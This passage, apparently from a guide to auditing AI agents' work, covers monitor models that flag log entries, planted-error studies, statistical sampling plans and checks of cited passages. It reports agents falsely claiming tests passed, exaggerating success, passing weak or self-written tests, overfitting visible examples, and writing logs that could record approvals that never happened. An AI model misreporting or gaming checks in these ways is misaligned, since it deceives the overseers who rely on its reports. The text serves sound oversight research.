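A reviewer can also rank the parts of a single source. The log of a long agent run may contain hundreds of entries, and a model acting as a monitor can suggest which to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in this role on AgentMonBench, a software-engineering benchmark with three subsets of 100 examples each.

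In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining document did not specify. In SilentSwap, they changed a program in five ways that contradicted its documentation but still passed the existing tests. FeedbackTrace is closest to a spot check. It uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the collection used in the two studies of agents' reports described earlier. Sun and colleagues cut each log just before the user objected to something the agent had done, such as a clean-up step that could delete data the user wanted to keep. The monitor had to describe the decision the user objected to and cite one or two log entries as evidence.

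The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph reorganises the material before the monitor reads it. For a log, a program that makes no model calls groups each user request with the resulting actions and replies, and links related tasks. For code, it groups conditions, operations and results, and links functions that depend on each other.

| Subset | What the score measures (0 to 1) | Original material | With the graph |
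|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Missing requirements identified (F1) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Overlap with the changed lines of code | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41–0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Sessions with at least one correct log entry cited | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |
| FeedbackTrace | Match with the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

The ranges cover the eight models. The best monitors cited a correct entry in 55% of sessions with the original logs and 61% with the graph. A reviewer who read only the cited entries would have seen direct evidence of the disputed decision in a little more than half of the sessions. That is a high rate for reading one or two entries from a log that averages about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but it is a weak basis for approving the rest unread.

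Monitors did worse on long logs, where reviewers need them most. For three models that Sun and colleagues examined more closely, the average hit rate with the original logs fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The researchers audited these models' failures with the graph and found that the monitor's input had included the relevant entries every time, so poor search was not the main problem. All eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

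The main test was easier than real supervision in one way, because Sun and colleagues told the monitor that every session contained a decision worth raising. In a further test, they mixed 50 sessions that contained such a decision with 50 that did not. Using the original logs, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert in 90% of the sessions with such a decision and 88% of those without. GLM-5.3 with the graph distinguished the two groups best, raising alerts in 54% and 16% respectively.

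False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare. If GLM-5.3's rates applied to decisive errors in the invented batch, it would flag about five of the ten bad runs along with 318 sound ones. A reviewer who read 100 of the flagged runs at random would find 1.7 errors on average, compared with 0.5 in 100 drawn at random from the whole batch. With Luna's rates, the average would be 0.51, so the monitor would barely help. Both estimates are rough because each rate comes from only 50 sessions.

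### Errors that the score misses

A reviewer who reads only from the top of the ranking will rarely encounter a type of error that does not raise the risk score. Suppose the score in the invented batch works perfectly for the three commission errors but treats the seven omission errors like sound summaries. The top 100 runs would contain all three commissions and, by chance, an average of 0.3 omissions. The lift would be a respectable 6.7, but the reviewer would have a 70% chance of seeing no omissions. If leaving out a problem lowered a summary's risk score below average, the omissions would rank toward the bottom, and the reviewer would find fewer of them than by reading at random.

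The reviewer could not tell this from the results. Every error found would have a high score, however poor the ranking, because the reviewer read only the top-scoring runs. The results would look the same whether the lower 1,900 runs contained seven errors or 700. Using the errors found to improve the score could make the problem worse, since they would all be of the type it already picks up. Metzger could estimate that 60% of major translation errors lay outside the top fifth only because he had also sampled the other four-fifths.

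Researchers can measure such gaps by planting errors and checking which ones model reviewers find. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, put 145 errors into 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each manuscript still contained the evidence against its errors, so a careful reader could have found them. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the claims raised this to 22.2%.

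The two models missed different errors. With text alone, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the altered numbers, while Qwen2.5-VL found 28% and 1%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising. Their overall scores would have been useless for ranking the manuscripts. On text alone, both models gave every group, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, an average score of 7.0–7.2 out of 10, whereas human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

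Newer models find far more errors, but their results are also uneven. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 reviewing systems on 30 papers containing 357 planted errors. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the misrepresented citations. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, retrieves and reads the cited papers, and it found 47% of the misrepresented citations. On the machine-learning papers, several systems found 58–60% of the citation errors and Skepthical had no advantage, apparently because the models' training had already covered that literature. A judge that scores a summary without reading its source is likely to have a similar weakness, especially on material its training covered poorly.

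The choice of judge can completely change the ranking. Given the same prompt, three leading models in that study differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Most systems also found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, but a subtle error, such as one missing item in a shopping cart, can be decisive.

Combining different models catches some of the errors that a single model misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so a different model is the better choice for a second opinion. The drawback of combining models is that each additional one flags more items, and Litvak did not measure how many of the flags were false.

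Pooling also can't remove a weakness that all the models share. The seven errors that every system missed were deletions, and missed deletions matter especially for summaries. Models and people may also notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human reviewers and a pool of AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. Planted errors can expose the gaps that researchers think to test for, but nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Reviewers have to read some low-scoring summaries too to find out what a score misses in their own batch, which is why part of the budget should be reserved for random picks.

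## Combining random and targeted checks

A reviewer can target the riskiest runs and still estimate how many errors the whole batch contains. Every run needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, which can be high for risky runs and low for the rest. The reviewer then counts each error as 1 divided by its run's chance of selection. An error in a run that had a 5% chance counts as 20, because on average 19 similar errors go unread for each one selected.

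### Weighting by inclusion probability

Suppose a reviewer has time to read only one of three summaries. Summary A looks risky, so the reviewer gives it an 80% chance of selection and gives B and C 10% each. An error in A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25, and an error in B or C counts as 1/0.1 = 10.

| Wrong summaries | Estimate after reading A | After reading B | After reading C | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
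| A only | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 |
| A and C | 1.25 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 |

The average is correct in both rows. Each wrong summary adds its own probability multiplied by the inverse of that probability, which is always 1. For a batch of any size, let yᵢ be 1 if item i is wrong and 0 if it is sound, and let qᵢ be its inclusion probability. The average estimate is then

Σ qᵢ × (yᵢ / qᵢ) = Σ yᵢ = K.

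Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If qᵢ is zero, the item drops out of the sum and no weight can bring it back.

Weighting keeps the estimate right on average even when the risk score is poor, but a poor score can still make the estimate far off in any one round. When A and C are both wrong, for example, no single reading gives the correct answer of 2. Compared with giving all three summaries an equal chance, targeting A cuts the variance from 2 to 0.25 if only A is wrong, but raises it from 2 to 7.25 if C is wrong too.

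### Stratified sampling

The easiest way to set the probabilities is to divide the batch into strata by risk score and sample at random within each. If the reviewer reads nₕ of the Nₕ runs in stratum h, each run there has an inclusion probability of nₕ/Nₕ. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any choice of strata, as long as the reviewer reads at least one run in each. Poorly chosen strata only make the estimate less precise.

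Under *proportional allocation*, the reviewer samples every stratum at the same rate. *Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate by setting each stratum's sample size nₕ in proportion to Nₕ × σₕ, where Nₕ is the number of items in the stratum and σₕ is their standard deviation. If a share pₕ of the items is wrong, σₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so when errors are rare, strata with higher error rates get a higher sampling rate.

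The table applies these rules to the invented batch, again assuming that the 100 highest-scoring runs contain four of the ten errors.

| Plan for 100 readings | Read from the top 100 | Read from the other 1,900 | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 5 | about 95 | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| Proportional | 5 | 95 | 0.5 | 13.7 |
| Neyman | 16 | 84 | 0.9 | 12.2 |
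| Top 100 only | 100 | 0 | 4 | no valid estimate |

Neyman allocation assigns only 16 of the 100 readings to the top 100 runs, because most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the 1,900 runs below them. It is the best plan for estimating the total but a poor one for catching errors. Even with this plan, the standard error is larger than the true total of ten, so 100 readings are too few to measure such a low error rate with useful precision.

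Neyman allocation also requires the error rate in each stratum, which the reviewer does not know in advance. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem when estimating how often a language model answers benchmark questions correctly. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning, and used the agreement within each group to approximate σₕ. On one general-knowledge benchmark, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to 91.4% of its level under simple random sampling. Their approximation reduced it to 83.7%, close to the 82.8% that true Neyman allocation would have given. Across four benchmarks, their method needed 15–28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

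The savings are modest, but the design is also conservative. Liu and colleagues added 0.75 to each group's estimated σₕ, and σₕ itself cannot exceed 0.5. Apart from rounding, the highest sampling rate in any group is therefore at most 1.67 times the lowest.

### A random reserve

A reviewer who mainly wants to catch errors can read all of the riskiest runs and use the remaining budget for a random sample of the rest. The riskiest runs then have an inclusion probability of 1, so an error in one of them counts once in the estimated total. Financial auditors do much the same. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, they should examine every item for which they cannot justify any sampling risk and sample from the others. They then scale up the errors in the sample and add those found in the fully examined items.

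Suppose the reviewer of the invented batch reads the 60 riskiest runs and finds three errors, then reads 40 of the other 1,940 at random and finds none. Each random reading represents 1,940/40 = 48.5 runs, so the estimate for the whole batch is

3 + 0 × 48.5 = 3.

But if 138 of the 1,940 runs had decisive errors, a random sample of 40 would still have just over a 5% chance of containing none of them. So at 95% confidence, the reviewer cannot rule out roughly 140 errors beyond the three already found. Reading the top 60 lowers that limit only by removing 60 runs from the pool.

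The other 1,940 runs contain seven errors. A random reserve of 40 misses all seven 86% of the time, which gives an estimated total of three. About 13% of the time it contains one, and the estimate rises to 51.5. The long-run average is ten, the true total, but a reviewer with one batch will see a number that is either too low or much too high. Reporting "three found, and up to about 140 more possible" is more informative than reporting an estimated total of three.

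Moving readings from the top of the ranking to the reserve lowers the limit:

| Riskiest runs read | Random reserve | Further errors still possible after a clean reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 493 |
| 80 | 20 | 265 |
| 60 | 40 | 138 |
| 0 | 100 | 57 |

A reserve of 10 or 20 can only reveal a very large gap in the risk score, such as a type of error that affects a fifth of the low-scoring summaries. That may be enough for a reviewer who regularly checks similar batches, because the random readings accumulate. If ten reserves of 40 contained no errors, they would put an upper bound of about 0.75% on the error rate among low-scoring summaries, provided that neither the summariser nor the work had changed.

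### Correcting a model's verdicts

Human readings can also correct the verdicts of a model that has checked every item. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used this approach in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* to test bc2, a program they built for California prosecutors. State law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. bc2 redacts these and other details, such as locations, and prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

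The researchers used the language model GPT-5.5 to look for missed details in 4,879 reports. They then selected some of these reports for a human reviewer. Short and long reports had very different probabilities of being selected.

| Reports | Number | Inclusion probability | Read by a human | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 words | 2,081 | 0.0384 | 78 | 26 |
| 250 words or more | 2,798 | 0.00715 | 25 | 140 |

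Short reports made up 43% of the collection but 76% of the human sample, so an unweighted average would mostly have described short reports. The method that Walia and colleagues used, design-based supervised learning, corrects for this. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average model verdict + (1/N) × Σ (human verdict − model verdict) / qᵢ,

where the sum covers the reports that the human read. If the model is nearly always right, the differences are mostly zero and the estimate is precise. If the model shares a weakness with bc2, the second term removes the resulting bias on average, because the human verdicts do not depend on the model.

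After the correction, 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained a detail that the law requires prosecutors to hide, and 6.7% contained something that bc2 was meant to remove. The weighting made it possible to apply 103 human readings to a much larger collection without treating the model's verdicts as the truth. But Walia and colleagues do not give the uncorrected rates alongside these figures, so it is unclear how much the correction changed them. The rates also describe 1,067 reports with narratives of at least 250 words, and the reviewer read only 25 long reports. One disagreement between the reviewer and the model on a long report would have counted 140 times.

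Walia and colleagues favoured short reports to make the reading feasible, not because they were riskier. A long report has more places where a name can be missed, and a long agent trajectory probably has more places for errors too. A reviewer who copied their sampling probabilities would save time but catch fewer errors.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, each item gets its own probability of being selected, usually in proportion to its risk score, and the reviewer again weights each error by the inverse of that probability. The method is common where failures are very rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot controller that fails in about 0.036% of trials. Uniform sampling would need about 2,800 trials for each failure, so the researchers sample risky scenarios more often.

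As summary C illustrated, the score can give real failures too little probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weights can then become so large that the estimate collapses. The usual protection, which serves the same purpose as a random reserve, is to spread a fixed share of the probability evenly over all items, as the robot researchers did. With a share of 20%, no item's weight can be more than five times what it would be under uniform sampling.

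Liu and colleagues also tried importance weights on individual benchmark questions and could not beat random sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the larger one, and the few of these that were sampled dominated the estimate. Strata are safer because every item in a stratum has the same weight, no matter how wrong its individual score is.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods to estimate how often a deployed classifier is wrong. Their algorithm has four steps:

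1. Divide the batch into strata, for example by the class that the classifier predicted.
2. Give each stratum a share of the checks in proportion to its size.
3. Within each stratum, draw items with probability proportional to sᵅ, where s is a score such as the classifier's uncertainty. The exponent α is between 0.25 and 1, and lower values make the probabilities more equal.
4. Look up the correct label for each item drawn, weight the errors by inverse probability, and combine the strata in proportion to their size.

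They simulated this on six datasets that were already fully labeled. The table shows each method's efficiency relative to random sampling, calculated as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method. A value of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many checks for the same precision.

| Dataset | Error rate | Checks | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
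| Company data (undisclosed source) | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (pen strokes) | 3.78% | 40 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains were largest where errors were rarest, which is encouraging for a batch with an error rate of 0.5%, but they depend on a good score. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling at seven of the eight sample sizes, with reported efficiencies of 0.81–0.99. Ratios calculated from the mean squared errors in the same table, roughly 0.93 to 1.07, suggest a smaller loss. Adding strata more than made up for the poor score.

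The combination can also fail. On the credit data, its efficiency was below 1 at four of eight sample sizes, with a low of 0.87. The 1.42 in the table was the highest of the eight, and the average was only 1.09. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combined method beats plain stratified sampling only if the score reduces the variance within strata on balance, though not necessarily in every stratum.

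A classifier is often wrong about a blurred digit when it assigns low confidence to its answer, so its uncertainty makes a good score. Uncertainty is a much weaker sign of error in language models, as the confident errors in the previous section showed. Reviewers of AI summaries should probably expect gains closer to those for the breast cancer or credit data until they have tested their own score.

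### Sampling in proportion to the stakes

So far, every decisive error has counted equally. Financial auditors care more about large sums and often use *monetary unit sampling*. ACCA's *Audit sampling* lists it as one of five principal selection methods under the international auditing standard ISA 530. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed an early version with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan and presented it in 1963.

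The auditor treats each dollar in the accounts as a separate unit, selects dollars at a fixed interval, and checks the items that contain them. Suppose five invoices for $800, $600, $300, $200 and $100 total $2,000, and the auditor selects every 500th dollar from a random starting point. The two largest invoices are certain to be in the sample, and the others have chances of 60%, 40% and 20%.

Stringer also wanted an upper limit on the total error that would work when errors are rare. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains why the standard formulas do not. They give a margin of error of zero when a sample contains no errors, and they are also unreliable when it contains some. In one simulation with an error rate of 1% and samples of 100, the true total was above the upper end of a standard 95% interval in 48.5% of samples, instead of the expected 2.5%.

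The Stringer bound starts by assuming that any wrong dollar is entirely wrong. After a clean sample of 100 dollars, the upper limit on error is therefore about 3% of the total value. Each error found raises the limit according to the share of the item that was wrong. In simulations, the bound has been at least as reliable as its stated confidence level, but it is often far too high. Nobody has fully explained why it works.

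For AI summaries, the reviewer would need another measure of what is at stake. It could be the value of the payments an agent made, the number of customer records it changed, or a scale on which deleting a database counts 100 times as much as editing a draft. A program should calculate the measure from the trajectory. If it used the summary instead, a run in which the agent deleted a database without mentioning it would get the same low weight as a routine run.

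Monetary unit sampling assumes that a $300 invoice cannot be overstated by more than $300. Even with a careful measure, the harm from an omission has no such limit. A run that appears to be a minor settings change may also have switched off a company's backups, and a scale based on known types of action could give it almost no weight. Inverse weighting would still give an unbiased estimate of the number of bad runs, but the upper limit on total harm would no longer be valid.

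Auditors have the same problem with debts missing from the books. A debt with no entry has no recorded dollars, so auditors can't select it. The PCAOB therefore tells them to sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as later payments when looking for unrecorded debts. For an AI summary, that source is the trajectory or document itself.

In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) add a model's risk score to this kind of audit. They show that, ideally, an auditor would select each transaction in proportion to its value multiplied by the share of it that is wrong. The auditor doesn't know that share, so the method uses the model's prediction instead. In simulations where predictions were within 10% of the truth, this required fewer checks than sampling by value alone.

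If the auditor does not know how accurate the model is, Shekhar and colleagues recommend sampling by value and using the scores only to reduce noise in the estimate. The calculation uses the completed checks to estimate how closely the scores track the real errors, and it gives the scores little weight if they track them poorly. This protects the auditor when a model that worked well at one company fails at the next.

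Their confidence limits also remain valid no matter when the auditor stops. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if the auditor looks at it after every check and stops when the result seems convenient. Shekhar and colleagues instead place imaginary bets against each possible value of the total error. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, and the chance that they ever multiply the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore rule out a value once the bets against it reach 20 times the starting stake.

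Shekhar and colleagues ran their main tests on simulated accounts in which every transaction was at least slightly wrong, whereas decisive errors in AI summaries are much rarer. They also usually aimed for an interval no wider than 5% of the total value. In the invented batch, that would be 100 runs, ten times the true number of errors. The method would let a reviewer stop safely at any point, but 100 readings would still be too few to measure an error rate of 0.5%.

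## Checking the passages a summary cites

A span check in the invented batch takes three minutes instead of an hour, so the budget covers one for every summary. But the reviewer sees only passages the summarising model selected.

### The steps of a span check

1. Pick one claim from the summary.
2. Open the passage it cites. In a document this might be a clause or a page, and in an agent's trajectory an entry in the log.
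3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, including any number, date or condition.
4. Read enough of the surrounding text to see whether it changes the meaning.

Suppose a contract summary states that the customer can cancel with 30 days' notice. The cited clause grants that right, so the claim passes the third step. But the next clause suspends the right for the first two years, so a customer who signed last month can't cancel. In an agent's log, the relevant context may be much further away. An entry may show that all tests passed, but if the agent edited the code again 40 entries later, that result no longer applies to the finished code.

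### Four ways a citation can fail

The cited passage may not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the model, 5–18% of the links did not open. For 3–13%, the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy either, so those pages had probably never existed. Software can screen for this failure. When Rao and colleagues let three models use a link checker to correct their own answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

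More often, the passage exists but does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used a language model to compare the cited claims with their sources. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reports that draw on more material therefore probably need more span checks, even though their long source lists make them look more thorough.

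A passage can also support a claim only when read out of context, as in the contract example. A reviewer who skips the fourth step will miss this, and so will a program that only checks that the quoted words appear in the source.

Finally, a true claim can rest on a poor source. A statement about a drug's side effects may match a personal blog word for word, but the blog gives the reader little reason to believe it. The reviewer has to judge whether the source is reliable as well as whether the claim matches it. This problem doesn't arise in a summary of one contract, but it can in a summary of an agent's work, because the evidence for a claim may be a test the agent wrote itself.

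### Failure rates in CITETRACE

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured citation failures on a much larger scale. They put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine to bicycles, to ten models with web search. They downloaded the cited pages and kept 761,495 usable pairs, each made up of a short extract from an answer and the page it cited. In the resulting dataset, CITETRACE, a language model classified each pair, giving it a score from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. Scores of 1 and 2 count as failures.

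| Dimension | Question | Example of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer–source fidelity | Does the page support the claim? | Nothing on the page supports it | 30.6% |
| Source suitability | Is this type of source credible on this subject? | A personal blog on a medical question | 27.1% |
| Intent–purpose alignment | Does the page's purpose fit the question? | A promotional page for a factual question | 5.1% |

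Most claims that distort their source do not count as failures in the fidelity rate. These include claims that drop an important qualifier, which score 4, and claims that reverse the source or present a hedged statement as certain, which score 3. Seo and colleagues found few such cases, since most claims had either full support or none, but a reviewer should still treat a reversed claim as a serious fault.

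A model can choose suitable sources and still cite them inaccurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations failed on suitability, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 30.1% failed on suitability and 12.3% on fidelity. Across all models, 0.42% of citations failed on all three dimensions, the rate expected if the failures were independent.

Even a low failure rate affects many answers when each has a lot of citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a fidelity failure rate of 13.1% and an average of 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure. If failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, about 83% of answers would contain one. Some of the gap comes from differences in length, but the gap also suggests that bad citations tend to occur in the same answers. A reviewer who finds one should probably check the rest of that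 summary.

GPT-4o mini, which did the scoring, agreed well with human raters on samples of 200 (Cohen's kappa of 0.79–0.88). Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the cited pages, and forums blocked them most often, so they regard their rates as lower bounds. The rates come from web search, and citations to a single document or log may be more reliable.

A failed citation is not necessarily a decisive error, because the claim may be true and supported elsewhere, or too minor to matter. At a failure rate of 30.6%, 2,000 span checks would find about 600 unsupported claims. The reviewer would then have to work out which ones mattered, and the three minutes per check do not include time for that.

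### The share of errors that span checks find

If the reviewer picks claims at random and each visible error affects one claim, the expected share of decisive errors found is

v × s × d.

Here v is the share of decisive errors visible in a cited passage, s is the share of cited claims the reviewer checks, and d is reviewer sensitivity.

In the invented batch, three of the ten errors are visible in this way, so v = 0.3. The budget covers 2,000 of the 8,000 claims, so s = 0.25. With d = 1, the reviewer finds 7.5% of the errors, or 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 from 100 full readings. The chance of finding at least one is

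1 − (1 − 0.25)^3 = 57.8%,

compared with 40.2% for full readings. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors in the passages they read, the average falls to 0.375 and the chance of finding at least one to 33%.

Span checks do better here even though most of the errors are invisible to them, because they are so cheap. Checking all four claims in a summary takes 12 minutes, a fifth of the time for a full reading. If d is the same for both methods, span checks find more errors per hour whenever v is above

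(claims per summary × minutes per span check) / minutes per full reading = (4 × 3) / 60 = 0.2.

Longer sources lower this threshold, and summaries with more claims raise it.

However, the share of errors found cannot exceed v. Checking all 8,000 claims would take 400 hours and find three errors. The other seven are omissions, which have no claim in the summary, so there is no citation to open. Auditors similarly distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded), and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this distinction to agents' records. A span check tests only occurrence, so a reviewer has to start from the source to test completeness.

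Span checks can also miss some commission errors. A claim that no other files were affected describes a whole run, so no single log entry can confirm it. If an agent falsely claims to have reviewed every file, it can cite one that it did open, and a span check may find nothing wrong. So v may be well below the share of commission errors.

### How often readers open citations

The value of s is usually small when nobody asks readers to check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine conversational AI systems. They gave no instructions about the references and recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still gave most systems an average satisfaction rating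 above 4 out of 5. Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary, and 12 students are too few to rank the systems.

Larger studies also found little checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults. When a results page had an AI-generated overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits. Many of those searches were presumably too trivial to need a check.

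In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI assistant. When an answer came with sources, participants clicked at least one source 26% of the time, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any. When the assistant was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Tasks with a click took 2.11 minutes on average, compared with 1.08 minutes for those without, so checking a simple fact added roughly a minute.

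People's own accounts suggest more checking than the behavioural studies do. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always. This is compatible with the behavioural studies, because someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say the same. Professional reviewers may be no more careful. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check the references in papers they reviewed.

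Citations can reassure readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. They randomly assigned participants to see answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got links from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

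Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the links were random, although relevant links raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and hovering over a link counted as a check. Random links seem to have raised trust mainly among participants who did not check them, since those who did check trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73 on average, not a significant difference).

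If the reviewer of the hypothetical batch opened one citation in each of 10% of the summaries, they would check 200 claims and have a 7% chance of catching one of the three visible errors. A supervisor who wants the 58% chance has to assign the checks and record that someone did them. Making the checks easier may also help. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed tended to prefer a display that tied an excerpt from the source to a specific claim.

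### Linking an agent's claims to its actions

When an agent claims that the tests pass, the useful citation is a link to the log entry where it ran them. Without the link, the reviewer has to search the log or trust the claim. One agent in the coding sessions described earlier claimed that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files for text. Requiring a link would have exposed the false claim, because there was no test run to link to.

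Most of a log is irrelevant to any one claim. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and judged that only 25% of the steps were evidence for the final answer. Their program uses a language model to pick out the pages that contain this evidence, and it found 86% of them. Checking only the selected pages is quicker, but a reviewer would miss about one relevant page in seven.

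Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, propose summaries of coding agents' work in which every item cites its step in the trajectory. The method has three parts:

- An extractor numbers the steps and sorts them into types such as searches, edits and test runs. It also records the results of commands and any failing tests.
- Fixed rules turn these events into short items that answer a code reviewer's questions, such as which checks the agent ran after its last edit, who wrote them, and whether the agent changed a test between runs. Where an item repeats the agent's own reasoning, a label marks it as the agent's explanation.
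- A checker looks up every citation to make sure that the log has such a step and that the quoted words, command or file path appear in it.

The checker rules out the first kind of citation failure, a missing passage, but the reviewer still has to check whether the claim follows from the step. Because the items come from the trajectory instead of the agent's closing message, they can include facts that the agent left out, such as a requirement it never acted on, if the rules are written to find them. Estes and colleagues have not yet tested the summaries on reviewers, but they rightly plan to measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes with and without them.

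Even a genuine pass from the project's own test can be misleading. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory, and a flush command is supposed to send it out immediately. In Django's output wrapper, this command did nothing. The coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B made every write trigger a flush but left the flush command itself broken.

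The official test wrote text, called the flush command, wrote more text, and checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The writes had already caused one, so the test passed. The patch also broke previously working output objects that could write but not flush. A reviewer who followed a link to this result would have confirmed that the test passed. To discover that the requested command still did not work, they would have had to read the test and compare it with the request. Gao does not estimate how often this happens.

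Tests that an agent writes for itself are even weaker evidence. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined four coding agents and confirmed 13 exaggerated claims of success. In one, an agent reported that its one test passed, but the code failed all three of the researcher's hidden tests. The two agents whose actions the researcher's program could read had run the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps, so skipped tests were not the problem for them.

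*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when coding agents were asked to build other agents. Built agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples their builders could see averaged only 9.9 on new cases. A claim about the score on visible examples would pass a span check, but the customer needs to know whether the agent works on new cases.

The log may also be poor evidence, because agents often write their own logs. Zhao constructs an example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one message, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues valid approvals has no record of an approval. When a lot depends on a claim, the citation should lead to a record that the agent cannot write or change, such as the server's own log.

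### Choosing which claims to check

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer picks claims at random. A reviewer can also pick claims based on whether the decision would change if they were false. In the two coding reports described earlier, the decision would change if the pull request didn't contain the claimed fix, but not if the number of items on the to-do list were wrong. Claims about outcomes, such as passing tests or completed payments, are often the ones to check.

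Suppose the reviewer uses the 2,000 span checks to check one claim per summary. Let q be the chance that, in a summary with a visible error, the reviewer picks the claim that contains it. If d = 1, the chance of finding at least one of the three errors is 1 − (1 − q)^3.

| How the reviewer picks the claim | q | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 57.8% |
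| By judgement, right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 1.8 | 93.6% |
| By judgement, always right | 1.00 | 3 | 100% |

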